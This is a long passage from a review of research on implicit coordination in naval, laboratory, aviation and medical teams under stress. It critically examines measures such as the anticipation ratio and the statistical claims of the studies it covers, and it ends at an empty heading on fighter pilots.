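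People volunteered somewhat more information per minute in the high-stress scenarios and asked for much more, so the results do not show that they stopped anticipating. The size of the increase in volunteered information is uncertain. Sperry defines a transfer as a message that nobody requested, but the coding scheme has no separate category for answers to questions, so many answers were probably counted as transfers. If every request drew one such answer, unprompted transfers rose only from 1.39 to 1.54 a minute. If none of the transfers were answers, they rose by the full 30 per cent. The high-stress scenarios also had more contacts, which gave people more to ask about and more to tell, and a count per minute does not show whether they volunteered more or less about each contact.

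The same thing happened within scenarios. Each scenario had a quiet opening of 11 minutes, a stretch of six minutes in which the work built up, and a final period in which the team dealt with the problems that had developed. Sperry gives the anticipation ratio for each:

| | First 11 minutes | Next 6 minutes | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stress scenarios | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| High-stress scenarios | 2.09 | 1.63 | 1.45 |

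In the low-stress scenarios, teams relied less on questions as events unfolded, which fits the idea that they were building and using a shared picture of the situation. In the high-stress scenarios, they began with a higher ratio, but it fell as the pressure mounted. Sperry had hoped the ratio would rise in both. Anticipation may work up to a certain load and then break down, which would be compatible with the early hypothesis that teams change strategy again at the highest loads. Alternatively, the ambiguous contacts in the harder scenarios may have made people's existing picture unreliable, in which case Rico and colleagues would expect more questions. The design does not make it possible to tell which explanation is right.

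The subordinates' ratings agree with the counts. After each scenario, they rated how well they could anticipate their leader's actions and decisions. On the weakest teams, ratings fell from 5.8 out of 7 after low stress to 4.9 after high stress, while on the best teams they fell only from 5.9 to 5.6.

Teamwork also suffered under high stress. The raters' average score for how well a team coordinated its behaviour fell from 5.0 under low stress to 4.1 under high stress. It fell from 6.2 to 5.7 among the best teams and from 3.5 to 2.0 among the weakest. The raters also saw more errors caused by poor communication. Green averaged all 15 teamwork items across all 12 teams and found no significant effect of stress. Sperry's narrower comparison may partly explain the disagreement. He dropped the five middling teams, which gave more weight to the weakest teams, where scores fell most. Some of the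 15 items, such as feedback and helping colleagues, also changed little in his data, so including them in an average would make the overall change smaller.

### The best leaders asked more questions

Sperry found that the best teams sent more transfers than the weakest, 3.63 a minute compared with 3.06, as the theory predicts. The two groups made requests at almost the same overall rate, but the difference between them went one way for leaders and the other way for subordinates.

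Subordinates on the best teams made 0.94 requests a minute, compared with 1.24 on the weakest teams. The leaders of the best teams requested information 0.51 times a minute, more than twice as often as the leaders of the weakest teams (0.23), even though their subordinates were already sending them slightly more information.

Sperry calculated an anticipation ratio by dividing the information that subordinates sent their leader by the information the leader requested. The weakest teams scored 3.42 and the best teams 1.69, so ranking teams by this ratio would have put the weakest first. Their ratio was high because their leaders seldom asked for anything.

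Sperry suspected that the better leaders knew what else they needed to find out. A weaker leader told of an unidentified contact might ask for its bearing and range, while a stronger one would also ask about its altitude, its track history, its radar emissions and whether fighters were in position to meet it. Sperry could not check this, because the psychologists had counted messages without recording how useful they were. In such a count, "It looks like an unknown contact" would count the same as a reply that gives the aircraft's height and speed and mentions that it has ignored every challenge. He recommended that later studies give each message a value.

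His explanation for the subordinates' silence is less convincing. He thought they asked less because their leaders told them more. The leaders of the best teams did send more transfers in total, 1.24 a minute against 0.78. But leaders in both groups gave out information at almost the same rate, 0.495 and 0.494 messages a minute, and announcements of what they had done added only 0.02 to the best teams' figure. Most of the additional transfers must have been something else. They may well have been reports to the battle group's commander and others outside the ship, since the leaders of the best teams also talked to outsiders more.

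Another of Sperry's findings better explains the difference. Subordinates on the weakest teams asked one another to do something 0.45 times a minute, against 0.17 on the best teams. In his example, a leader orders his team at the start to warn approaching aircraft at 25, 15 and 10 miles. On a good team, the responsible officer sends all three warnings without a reminder, while on a weak team somebody has to prompt him each time. If this is what happened, the best teams needed fewer requests because they remembered an explicit instruction. That takes a shared understanding of the plan, but not much insight into what a colleague is thinking.

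The best teams also made more acknowledgements, 2.10 a minute against 1.28. An acknowledgement tells the sender that the message has arrived and need not be sent again, though someone trying only to reduce overhead might cut it first because it carries no new information about the aircraft. Sperry suggests that some of the weakest teams' requests were repeats to leaders who had not answered.

When the load went up, the best and weakest teams also differed in whom subordinates messaged, although the difference was not statistically significant. Subordinates on the best teams sent 40 per cent more messages to one another and only 3.5 per cent more to the leader. On the weakest teams they sent 8 per cent more to one another and 58 per cent more to the leader, when he had the least attention to spare.

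None of this shows that questions or acknowledgements made the teams good. Sperry compared four teams with three without accounting for the training each had received. The teams with leader's updates had the highest and most uniform scores after training, so several of them were probably among his top four, and he was partly comparing trained teams with untrained ones. He also tested more than 56 measures of communication for the effects of team quality, stress, period and their combinations. That makes well over 300 tests, of which about 17 would be significant by chance at his 5 per cent threshold even if there were no real effects. The rise in requests under high stress, with a p-value of 0.002, is better supported than most of the differences between good and bad teams. The leaders' habit of asking for information has a p-value of 0.015 and needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

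### Hearing the leader's view can lead a team astray

Before the training experiment, researchers at Monterey had tested similar updates from leaders in a December 1991 experiment known as SAINT. Teams had to judge whether aircraft were hostile, and the researchers varied time pressure, uncertainty, ambiguity and whether subordinates received their leader's current assessment. Gough (1992), in *The Effects of Team Leader Feedback on Situation Assessment*, found that teams who received the leader's assessment did less explicit coordination but made more errors, and did not feel that their workload was lower.

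Someone who only counted messages would see the drop in talk as a sign of a shared mental model and miss the errors. Gough found some evidence of confirmatory bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, and recommended more research on it. A subordinate who hears that the leader thinks a contact is a hostile fighter may interpret an unclear signal as further evidence of a fighter and see no reason to raise a doubt.

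A later experiment in the series, CHIPS, points in the same direction. According to Sperry's summary, teams performed worse when the researchers introduced more stress, more risk and more feedback to subordinates. He lists the three together, so his summary does not show how much of the decline was due to feedback.

SAINT may be the experiment that Serfaty, Entin and Volpe published in 1993. Both came out of Alphatech's work on naval teams, put teams under time pressure, and studied what happens when a leader shares his assessment. Sperry does not say that they are the same, and until someone settles the question, the two should not count as independent evidence. If they are the same, an experiment that people cite in favour of implicit coordination also produced a warning about it.

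The teams with updates scored highest in the training experiment, so it did not repeat SAINT's bad result. One possible reason is that the subordinates in these teams had learned how to use the reports and had taken the rest of the course, whereas in SAINT the feedback was one of the conditions under study. Another is that SAINT counted errors in judging contacts, while raters in the training experiment scored how well a team reported, monitored and responded, often in situations with no settled answer. A team that confidently adopted its leader's mistake might therefore still have scored well.

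Green recommended that any crew trained to use the reports also learn to speak out when they disagree, because a subordinate may hold a critical fact that the leader lacks. The instruction to speak only about what differs from the leader's picture should already prompt this, but following it requires a junior officer to notice the discrepancy, trust his own reading and contradict his superior over an open channel, all while busy. Staying silent is easier, and the leader will probably take silence for agreement.

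### A course that taught the behaviour it was judged by

The naval series gives reasonable evidence that a short course can change how professionals communicate, and that raters then think better of their work. It gives much weaker evidence about why, because the researchers measured whether people coordinated in the ways the course had just taught them. If a team volunteers more information an hour after watching videos about doing so, this mainly shows that its members paid attention to the videos.

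The performance scores are a better test, because the course did not teach anyone to identify aircraft. But the same officers scored performance and teamwork from the same runs, and they may score a team that sounds calm and well organised generously on both. The course also taught people to recognise stress and help overloaded colleagues, as well as to anticipate needs, and any of these could have raised their scores. Serfaty links the improvement to "a dramatic shift" in coordination and communication. With eight trained teams, though, it is hard to show that the teams that changed their communication most also improved most. A better design would give one group only the practice in volunteering information and another only the rest of the course.

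The experiment also did not measure shared knowledge directly. Before some scenarios, team members filled in a questionnaire that was supposed to show how far they shared a mental model. The items that Green reproduces are mostly opinion questions about teamwork, such as whether it is a good idea to point out a colleague's error during a mission, or whether people should be able to anticipate one another's needs. Officers could agree on every item and still disagree about what a contact was doing. The researchers therefore relied on the anticipation ratio as evidence of a shared model, but in this experiment the ratio favoured leaders who failed to ask.

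All of these teams did the same kind of work, each under a single leader. With rules of engagement and standard warnings, they already knew much of what to expect from one another. They ran their final scenarios immediately after the training, so nobody knows how long its effects lasted. The programme planned to take the methods that worked in the laboratory and test them again at sea.

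## Laboratory experiments with newly formed teams

The officers in the naval experiments already shared a profession and its procedures. Newly formed teams of students or paid volunteers share much less, so an experimenter can decide what each person knows, who can see whom and how hard the task is, and can change one of these at a time. The drawbacks are that many of these teams work together for less than two hours and that nobody comes to harm if they fail.

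### Preparing teams before the work begins

In 1999 Stout, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Milanovich used a simple simulation called Gunship to study how planning, shared mental models and volunteering information were related. Sterling and Lickteig, in *Command and Control Planning and Teamwork*, report that the teams that planned better had more similar mental models, volunteered more information and made fewer errors under high workload. Hoeft reports that the better-performing teams supplied more information in advance specifically when the workload was high. But Stout and her co-authors found no significant relationship between how similar a team's models were and how much information it supplied in advance.

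So planning was associated with both similar mental models and volunteering information, but similar models were not associated with volunteering. Planning may affect volunteering more directly. If two people agree beforehand that one of them will call out every new threat, they can keep to the agreement even if they think about the task differently. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest link between similar models and volunteering. And people who plan well may be more capable, in which case they might have volunteered more without any planning.

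Preparation does not always have this effect. Zimmermann lists a simulator study in which St Pierre and co-authors briefed some medical teams before they treated an infant who was hard to ventilate. Implicit coordination made up 29 per cent of all coordination in the briefed teams and 18 per cent in the others, which the researchers counted as no difference.

Sterling and Lickteig's own data come from an established army staff. Over six simulated missions, members of its four groups rated their own planning while observers rated their teamwork. The two ratings of planning and coordination fell on the same side of the midpoint in 19 of 22 comparisons. However, the two groups with the most senior officers received much higher teamwork ratings than the other two, so experience could explain much of the agreement. One of the junior groups rated its planning higher than any other group did, but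 observers thought its teamwork poor.

Researchers can also cross-train a team by teaching its members one another's jobs. Volpe and co-authors studied cross-training in 1996, and Cannon-Bowers and co-authors repeated and extended that work in a 1998 experiment on cross-training and workload. Sterling and Lickteig count cross-training among the ways to teach anticipation. The better teams in the 1996 experiment volunteered more under both light and heavy workloads. This makes sense if the benefit comes from knowing what a colleague's job requires, because that knowledge doesn't depend on workload.

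Urban and co-authors looked at questions as well as offers. According to Hoeft, their 1993 experiment found that under high workload the better teams asked more questions overall, but fewer about resources and responsibilities. In their 1995 follow-up, the better teams asked fewer questions overall. The 1993 result suggests that the subject of a question matters. A team that has to ask who is responsible for something when it is busy did not settle it earlier, but a question about the situation may be worth the time, as it seems to have been for the best naval leaders. Urban and co-authors wrote that members of the better teams in the 1995 study might have anticipated one another's needs, or might just have expressed themselves more clearly, which would also have reduced the need for questions.

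### Less time and more work

Butchibabu and co-authors claim that teams who shift to implicit coordination under time pressure finish sooner, and they cite two experiments. In one, the naval training experiment, anticipation did not differ between low and high stress. The claim therefore depends largely on the other, Shah and Breazeal's 2010 study of how teammates coordinate while planning their actions. Hoeft reports a similar result from a 1993 experiment by Serfaty, Entin and Volpe, in which anticipation ratios were higher under high time pressure than under low or moderate pressure.

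Cutting the time for a task affects a team's communication differently from adding more tasks. A team given 10 minutes instead of 20 for the same task needs the same information as before, but each question takes up a larger share of its time. If the team instead has twice as many fires to fight, its members also have twice as much to find out and tell one another, so even a team that anticipates well may talk more. This might be why the evidence for a shift to implicit coordination is better in experiments that speed teams up than in those that give them more work.

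An experiment using a wildfire-command simulation tested how a heavier workload affects teams. Forty teams of three people, whose average age was about 23, directed fire trucks, bulldozers and helicopters to protect houses and forest. Each team completed two 12-minute missions. In the harder mission, two fires broke out at each stage instead of one, and another followed 100 seconds later. Team members talked over headsets and couldn't see one another because of partitions. The researchers also varied how much team members depended on one another. In some teams, everyone had one vehicle of each kind and the same information. In the others, each person controlled all the vehicles of one kind and received different information.

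Teams spent a larger share of their time talking in the harder mission. Their utterances were longer and their speech was slower, but they did not speak more often. The researchers had predicted shorter and faster speech. In teams where each person controlled one kind of vehicle, a few people also did more of the talking. Much of the extra burden fell on whoever controlled the helicopters, because the others relied on that person to find the fires.

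In the harder mission, teams that spent more time talking tended to lose fewer houses and trees. Workload questionnaires accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding three measures of speech raised this to 49 per cent. These results are evidence against the idea that a busy team does best by saying less. The researchers suggest that these teams found implicit coordination difficult because they could not see one another and had hardly worked together.

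The researchers measured who spoke, for how long and in what pattern, but did not separate questions from offers of information, so the experiment cannot show whether the teams shifted towards volunteering information.

### Shared knowledge and good knowledge

Hoeft tested the supposed link between shared models and implicit coordination more directly. Pairs of students at the University of Central Florida exchanged information over chat to plan routes for one unmanned aircraft and one unmanned ground vehicle. She varied how much the partners' knowledge of the task overlapped and whether they believed it overlapped. She also measured how good each person's own model of the task was. She did not vary workload, so the experiment does not test whether workload changes how people coordinate.

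Hoeft separated the start of implicit coordination from what followed. She expected people to volunteer more if they believed their partner shared their understanding, since they would trust the partner to interpret an offer correctly. She expected actual overlap in understanding to affect how the partner responded, and the quality of people's knowledge to affect how well the pair then worked together.

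The results only partly supported these ideas. In the 60 pairs she analysed, the quality of a person's own mental model best predicted whether they started to coordinate implicitly. Actual overlap between partners' models and belief in that overlap were weaker predictors. A person who understands route planning well can see that a blocked road matters to whoever is driving the ground vehicle, even if the partner has not yet realised it. People with better models may also have more information worth passing on. Either way, making each member good at the task might lead a team to volunteer more information than making everyone think alike would.

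Pairs tended to communicate more when they were wrong about whether they shared an understanding. Some thought they shared one when they did not, which psychologists call false consensus, and others shared one without realising it, which is called pluralistic ignorance. False consensus may be normal among strangers. Hoeft cites the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's argument that people use their own knowledge as a first guess at what others know, and so tend to overestimate how much they have in common. A new team might therefore talk a lot because its members keep discovering that they share less than they assumed.

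Hoeft excluded nine of 69 pairs, two of them because the partners never messaged each other. The wildfire researchers also excluded two teams because the whole team or one member barely spoke. Excluding such teams makes sense in a study of messages, but it removes the teams most likely to have coordinated silently, along with those that did not coordinate at all.

Other researchers have questioned whether teammates need the same information. For *Information Distribution in Complex Systems to Improve Team Performance*, Sperling (2005) ran one experiment in a driving simulator, where teams had to find their way, and another in a Black Hawk helicopter simulator. He varied how the information was divided between crew members. Crews performed better when each person received the information relevant to their own task and had limited access to the rest. Dividing information this way still carries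 a risk, because when something unexpected makes one person's information important to the other, the person who has it must realise this and speak up.

### The block-delivery experiment

Butchibabu and co-authors varied the complexity of the task. They formed 13 teams of four, mostly students, and gave them about ten minutes of practice. Each person steered a robot around a computer map of nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to bring to a drop zone. Players could see only the blocks in their current room and could not see their teammates' robots. They sat behind boards in silence and communicated by choosing messages from menus. Everyone received $10, and the fastest team won another $40.

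The easiest task was to collect six blue blocks. The middle one was to deliver 16 blocks in two sequences of alternating colours, and each player could deliver only one colour. The hardest was to deliver six blocks in a fixed order involving five colours. It had the same number of blocks as the easiest, but players had to work out whose block should come next. The last row of this table is calculated from the two above it.

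| | Easiest task | Middle task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per block | 15.3 | 20.7 | 26.3 |
| Messages per block | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Messages per minute | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

When coordination was harder, teams sent more than twice as many messages per block. Each block also took longer to deliver, so messages per minute rose by only about 40 per cent.

Across the 13 teams, people volunteered information about ten times as often as they asked a question or gave an order. The game gave them a strong reason to volunteer it, because nobody could see what the others had found, and asking a question meant choosing from menus and then waiting for a teammate to do the same.

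To find out what made teams fast, the researchers compared the five quickest teams with the five slowest, leaving out the middle three. The quickest teams volunteered information at a higher rate on the middle and hardest tasks, but there was no significant difference on the easiest. The measure favours fast teams, however, which weakens this result as evidence for implicit coordination. If two teams each send 18 unprompted messages while delivering six blocks, and one takes two minutes while the other takes three, their rates are nine and six messages a minute, although they volunteered the same amount. Counting messages per block would avoid this problem.

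The anticipation ratio also avoids this problem, because a shorter time affects both halves of the ratio equally. The quickest teams had higher ratios on the two harder tasks. However, a typical team sent only about 20 messages in the hardest task, of which perhaps two were questions or orders, so one question more or less would change its ratio a great deal.

The researchers were mainly interested in what people volunteered. They distinguished "deliberative" messages, which concerned blocks the team still had to deliver, from "reactive" ones, such as a player announcing that he was waiting outside the drop zone. On the hardest task, the quickest teams sent deliberative messages at a higher rate than the slowest teams (p = .039), which the researchers present as their main finding.

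That result does not meet the paper's own standard. Because the researchers compared the teams on three tasks, they divided the usual threshold of .05 by three and required a p-value below .017. For the anticipation ratio on the hardest task, the paper reports a t value of 2.93 with eight degrees of freedom and a p-value of .012, but a two-sided test with that t value gives a p-value of about .019, which would also miss the threshold. The difference in volunteering on the middle task meets the threshold, with p below .01, although the problem with rates still applies.

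The paper concludes that teams do better when people tell one another their next goal. But the deliberative category also includes messages that reveal nothing about what the sender intends to do, such as a report that a room contains a yellow block when the team still needs one. The quickest teams may have been better at leaving out facts that no longer mattered to anyone. The easiest task provides some support for this, because the slowest teams sent significantly more reactive updates in it. Announcing one's position is of little use when any blue block will do and the team needs only six.

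The idea is worth testing properly because, if it is right, it would give trainers something more useful to teach than "volunteer more". Butchibabu and co-authors say researchers still need to find out whether teams trained to send more deliberative messages perform better.

### Teams that cannot talk at all

Some experiments remove messages and look for coordination in how people move. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* reports on 34 teams, each with two medics and two engineers, who met online to rescue victims on a map. Participants saw only a small area around themselves and icons showing where their teammates were. Engineers had to clear rubble before medics could reach some victims. The most critical victims needed a medic and an engineer side by side, and teams could rescue them only in the first three minutes of the five-minute mission.

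The researchers' most successful measure captured how well medics and engineers divided the map:

specialisation = E × (1 − O).

O, the overlap between the two roles, is the number of squares that both visited divided by the number that either visited. E compares how widely the roles ranged. A role has high entropy if it spreads its time over many squares, and E is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two roles' entropies to the larger entropy. If medics and engineers each visit 40 squares, ten of them the same, they visit 70 squares between them, and O is 10/70, or 0.14. If their entropies are 5.0 and 4.5, E is 0.9 and specialisation is about 0.77.

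Specialisation correlated with team score (r = .38), but the benefit levelled off. Teams with low specialisation averaged 233 points, while those with medium and high specialisation averaged 500 and 506. In the best teams, medics and engineers stayed closer together while they could still save the critical victims, then spread out to rescue the others separately. The weakest teams did not make this change.

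People could have done much of this alone, although it looks like the anticipation and adjustment that theorists describe. Everyone knew the three-minute rule and could see the icons. A medic who moved off after three minutes might have been responding to the clock without considering what the engineers would do. The paper also attributes nearly half of the effect of specialisation to the team's "collective intelligence", but it measured this partly by the share of possible tasks that players completed, which is very close to the score it was supposed to explain. The experiment did not vary workload or time pressure, so it shows that strangers can divide a space without talking, but not that they do so more under pressure.

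A laboratory version of keyhole surgery shows more clearly how one person anticipates another. In this experiment, which Zimmermann summarises, Zheng and co-authors had one person pick up a thread with a grasper and another cut it with scissors. They compared these pairs with single operators who held one instrument in each hand. The pairs took 12.1 seconds on average, and the single operators took 18.3. The scissors started to move before the grasper had a firm hold in 96 per cent of cases for pairs and 45 per cent for single operators. Zheng and co-authors had expected pairs to anticipate more as they practised, but they found no significant effect of practice, and the pairs' overall rate of 96 per cent left little room for improvement.

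### Learning from teams that have just met

In theory, implicit coordination under pressure depends on shared understanding, which takes time to build. If a team of strangers does not shift to implicit coordination when the workload rises, the theory could still be right, because the members may not yet share enough understanding. But when strangers volunteer most of their information after ten minutes of practice, a long shared history cannot be a requirement, at least for a simple task with a few rules that everyone has just learned. Experiments with new teams are therefore more useful for ruling out requirements for implicit coordination than for showing what experienced crews do.

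Researchers can narrow the gap by keeping new teams together and repeating the task. Riethmüller and co-authors did this with student anaesthesia teams, and Zimmermann tabulates the results. Each simulated case had a routine phase and then a sudden, dangerous complication. As the teams completed more cases, they spent more of the routine phase coordinating implicitly and less of it coordinating explicitly. Neither kind of coordination changed significantly during the complications.

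This result suggests that practice on ordinary work may not teach a team to manage an emergency with few words. It could still be a good sign if the students were right to keep asking questions when something unfamiliar happened. Judging from the reported statistics, there were only about six teams, too few to rule out a change in the complication phase. A complication also brings both extra work and surprise, and the study cannot show which of them kept the students talking.

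Zimmermann designed her study of acute care teams around the same kind of repetition. The teams met the same emergency several times in a simulator, and she tracked the total number of words they used, the number of words per communication, the ambiguity of their remarks and the share of tasks they coordinated without speaking. The last measure improves on counting requests and transfers because it captures silent action. The others are based on the idea that people with common ground can say less and still be understood. The first time, a doctor may have to name the drug, the dose and the person who should give it. By the third time, "Same again" may be enough. The shorter remark would be ambiguous to an outsider but may be clear to the team. A researcher has to check what the listener did next to tell efficient shorthand from a misunderstanding.

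Teams that repeat a task several times in an afternoon still have far less shared experience than teams that have worked together for years. Blickensderfer and co-authors provide some evidence about longer partnerships in a study of tennis doubles, which Zimmermann also includes. They asked players how likely their team was to respond in various ways in a set of match situations, and rated how promptly partners moved in response to each other during play. Partners with more experience of the game and of each other had more similar expectations, and those with more similar expectations adjusted to each other more readily.

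Stout and her colleagues failed to find this link between shared understanding and implicit coordination, and it was weak in Hoeft's pairs. The results may differ because of how long the partners had known each other, or equally because of the task. A tennis player can see when a partner has moved and must then cover the open half of the court, while Hoeft's students had to judge what someone at another computer did not know. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give long-standing partners and strangers the same task, then make it harder for both.

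## Observation of aircrews, control rooms and medical teams

To study how experienced people coordinate, researchers film or observe pilots, anaesthetists, reactor operators and emergency staff, either at work or in simulators realistic enough to require the same skills. They then compare quiet phases of the job with demanding ones, or good crews with poor ones. They usually can't choose the crews or control the work, so a demanding phase may differ from a quiet one in many ways besides workload.

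### How observers turn a recording into numbers

Burtscher, Manser and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptation in anaesthesia team coordination in response to a simulated critical event*, filmed 15 pairs of trainee anaesthetists and anaesthesia nurses as they anaesthetised a mannequin in a real operating theatre. While they were placing the breathing tube, the mannequin's heart stopped. A psychologist watched the videos and gave each act of coordination one of 33 codes, such as a request for information, noting who did it and when it began and ended. The researchers grouped the codes into categories and analysed two of them, information management (exchanging and discussing information) and task management (distributing and arranging the work). Each person's score for a category was the percentage of a phase they spent on it.

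A second psychologist coded two of the 15 videos, to check how far the results depended on who did the coding. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 80 per cent of acts and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Burtscher and colleagues reached kappas of 0.84 for information management and 0.72 for task management.

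A high kappa shows that coders apply a label consistently, but the label may still misdescribe what the person was doing. In Zimmermann's example, someone who keeps looking at the patient's monitor during a resuscitation may be checking whether a shock has worked, or may be unsure how to go on. Coders would record both as monitoring, which researchers often treat as implicit coordination.

The results also depend on whether researchers count acts or time them. Zimmermann notes that in research on anaesthesia and cockpit crews, explicit acts outnumbered implicit ones, but implicit coordination took up more time. An order may last two seconds, while a nurse can watch a colleague's hands for minutes.

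### Quiet and demanding phases

Gudela Grote and co-authors (2010) analysed 42 airline crews in a simulated "clean approach", in which the aircraft comes in to land with its flaps retracted. According to Zimmermann, the crews coordinated implicitly more often in phases with a high task load. But the effect disappeared when the researchers compared relative frequencies within each crew.

Implicit acts can increase in number without making up a larger share of a crew's coordination. Suppose, as an invented example, that a crew performs 40 acts of coordination in a quiet phase, 10 of them implicit, and 60 in a busy phase, 15 of them implicit. Implicit acts have increased by half but are still a quarter of the total. The theory predicts a change in this share, so the comparison within crews is the better test, and it showed no shift.

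Implicit coordination was also associated with poorer performance in these crews. Grote and co-authors suggested that it works poorly in complex situations with a high workload, because the crew's standard procedures and shared assumptions may not fit, and people may realise too late that they need to make a decision.

An earlier comparison by Grote and other co-authors gives the theory more support. Cockpit crews communicated implicitly more often during approach and landing than during take-off. Procedures were highly standardised in both phases, but only approach and landing had a high task load. Even then, explicit communication was more common than implicit, and crews that coordinated more explicitly tended to perform better.

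Standardisation may affect implicit coordination more than task load does. In a 2009 study of anaesthesia teams, Zala-Mezö and co-authors found more implicit coordination in highly standardised phases, but not when the task load was high. People following the same procedure already know what comes next and have less to ask, however busy they are. If the busiest part of a job also has the strictest procedures, a researcher can easily mistake the effect of the procedures for an effect of pressure.

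Manser and co-authors had a trained observer record how anaesthesia teams coordinated in 24 heart operations. During critical episodes, team members coordinated mostly by monitoring one another. They also talked slightly more to assess the situation, plan and make decisions. Someone watching a colleague may be about to help unasked, but a record of monitoring does not show that they then gave help or information.

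When the mannequin's heart stopped in Burtscher and colleagues' experiment, the share of time trainees spent on information management rose from 2.8 to 8.8 per cent, and the share nurses spent on it rose from 4.1 to 10.6 per cent. Time spent on task management did not change significantly. The information category combines questions, answers and volunteered facts, so the increase does not show whether the pairs coordinated more or less implicitly, but they did not save time by exchanging less information.

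Pairs in which the trainee's information management increased more also decided on treatment sooner (r = −0.49). This result is weak because the researchers reported a one-sided p-value of .03, which would be about .06 in a two-sided test, and none of the other seven correlations they tested was significant. The change in how people coordinated had no detectable relationship with how long they then took to restore the heartbeat.

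A year earlier, Burtscher and other co-authors had found a different pattern. The review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* reports that they filmed 40 anaesthesia cases and found that the better teams increased their task management during non-routine events (t(20) = −2.75), while information management did not change. Burtscher and colleagues think the type of event may explain the difference. The earlier cases included various problems, but a stopped heart calls for a standard resuscitation protocol, which leaves teams less to decide about who does what.

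Timing may matter too. *Coordination patterns related to high clinical performance in a simulated anesthetic crisis* (2009) concerns malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. Burtscher and colleagues report that the better teams in that study shared more information, but that information management predicted performance only in the first five minutes. Averaging over the whole crisis could hide such an effect.

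Riethmüller and co-authors studied student anaesthesia teams that at first coordinated implicitly much less in routine phases than in complications. With practice, the teams came to coordinate routine work more implicitly. A difference in how a team coordinates in routine work and in a crisis may therefore depend on how long the team has been practising, even when the crisis stays the same.

### Talking to the room

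When a nurse reads out "Pressure's eighty" to nobody in particular, the people who hear it decide whether it matters to them, so the nurse does not have to work out who needs to know. Kolbe, Grote and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring and talking to the room*, treat such remarks, along with monitoring teammates, as forms of implicit coordination that tend to arise spontaneously in high-risk teams. A remark to the room helps coordinate the team only if someone responds to it, so they studied which behaviours follow one another more often than chance would predict.

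Such remarks save the speaker effort but take up the listeners' attention. If a remark interrupts ten people for five seconds each, the team loses 50 seconds of attention. That may be worthwhile when one of them urgently needs the fact and the speaker cannot tell which, but not when they can all see the monitor.

In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024) transcribed four real and four simulated cases handled by trauma teams of nine to 14 people at a Swedish regional hospital. They coded more than 4,200 utterances. Remarks addressed to the whole team made up 17 per cent of all utterances in the real cases and 20 per cent in the simulated ones.

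Many of these remarks were not implicit coordination. In the real cases, speakers volunteered a fact in only a fifth of the remarks about information that they made to the whole team. In others, they confirmed something, reviewed what the team had done, or asked a question. They assigned work in 38 per cent of the remarks about tasks. "Who can fetch the ultrasound?" is a request, even though the speaker addresses everyone.

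The table shows the main types of talk about information, whether people addressed it to the whole team or to one person. The last two rows are calculated from the counts above them.

| | Real cases | Simulated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 383 (24%) | 276 (23%) |
| Confirmations | 324 (21%) | 245 (21%) |
| Volunteered information | 208 (13%) | 139 (12%) |
| Answers to requests | 110 (7%) | 178 (15%) |
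| Volunteered items and answers, per request | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Volunteered items, per request | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The trauma teams asked for information nearly twice as often as they volunteered it. (The paper's discussion puts the volunteered share at just under 10 per cent, which matches its share of all utterances rather than of talk about information.) The 13 per cent figure may be somewhat low, because the researchers coded reviews and general assessments of the situation separately, and people can volunteer those too.

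The simulated cases also show that the anticipation ratio can be misleading. Dividing all transfers by requests gives a higher ratio in the simulator, although people there volunteered slightly less per request. The ratio was higher because the simulated cases had more recorded answers. Fornander and colleagues think most of the extra answers came from the instructor, who had to supply whatever the mannequin could not show. In the real cases, some answers probably came from the patients, whose words the researchers did not transcribe.

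The study included only four real cases and did not compare quiet and busy periods, so it cannot show whether teams coordinate differently when their workload rises. Two of the real patients had stable vital signs, while the simulated patients were generally in worse condition. The study does show that real trauma teams can rely heavily on questions.

The researchers also looked for closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message back and the sender confirms it. Trainers teach this as a safeguard against misunderstanding. It accounted for 7.7 per cent of utterances in the simulator but only 3.6 per cent in real cases, where people mostly acknowledged a message with "yes" or "OK". The simulated emergencies may have been more intense, or people may have followed their training more closely because they expected someone to assess them. If so, other simulator studies of professionals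 may also exaggerate how explicitly they communicate at work.

The benefit of talking to the room seems to depend on the problem. Burtscher and colleagues cite research in which intensive care teams made more accurate decisions when people reasoned aloud and talked to the room. Fornander and colleagues note that studies have linked such talk to better diagnosis but not to better performance in resuscitation. A listener may have information that the diagnosis needs, whereas everyone in a resuscitation is working through the same algorithm, so "The systolic pressure is at 80" may be enough to make them act. Fornander and colleagues suggest testing whether facts alone are enough in such work and whether less familiar problems require someone to say what the facts mean.

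### Overhearing and watching

Toups and Kerne observed how firefighters coordinate at work. Zimmermann reports that the firefighters listened to other people's radio exchanges to learn what those people were doing and how the incident was developing. They also paid attention to background sounds around them and over the radio, a practice Toups and Kerne call ambient monitoring.

An explicit message between two parties can therefore help a third coordinate implicitly. Suppose a commander tells one crew to enter by the back door. A second crew that overhears the order can keep its hose clear of that door without asking or being told. A researcher coding the exchange would record one instruction and one reply but might miss the second crew's adjustment. If the commander had used a private channel to reduce radio traffic, the second crew would have had to ask or go without the information.

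Cutting a message saves time for the two people who would have exchanged it, but others may have been relying on overhearing it.

Yan Xiao's two studies of trauma resuscitation and anaesthesia teams, which Zimmermann also summarises, suggest that explicit talk was fairly rare except when the team reached a decision point and had to assess or reassess the situation. Otherwise people followed protocols, watched the leader and handed him what he needed, offered help before anyone asked, or worked out what to do next from what their colleagues were doing. Coordination broke down when people failed to state a problem aloud.

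Xiao's teams seem to talk much less than Fornander and colleagues' teams, but both descriptions can be accurate. Fornander and colleagues counted utterances, so their percentages would leave out a nurse who silently held out the right instrument, whereas Xiao included such actions. Neither approach gives a single figure for how much of a team's work is implicit, because there is no obvious way to count silent adjustments that succeed.

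### Fighter pilots attacking and under attack

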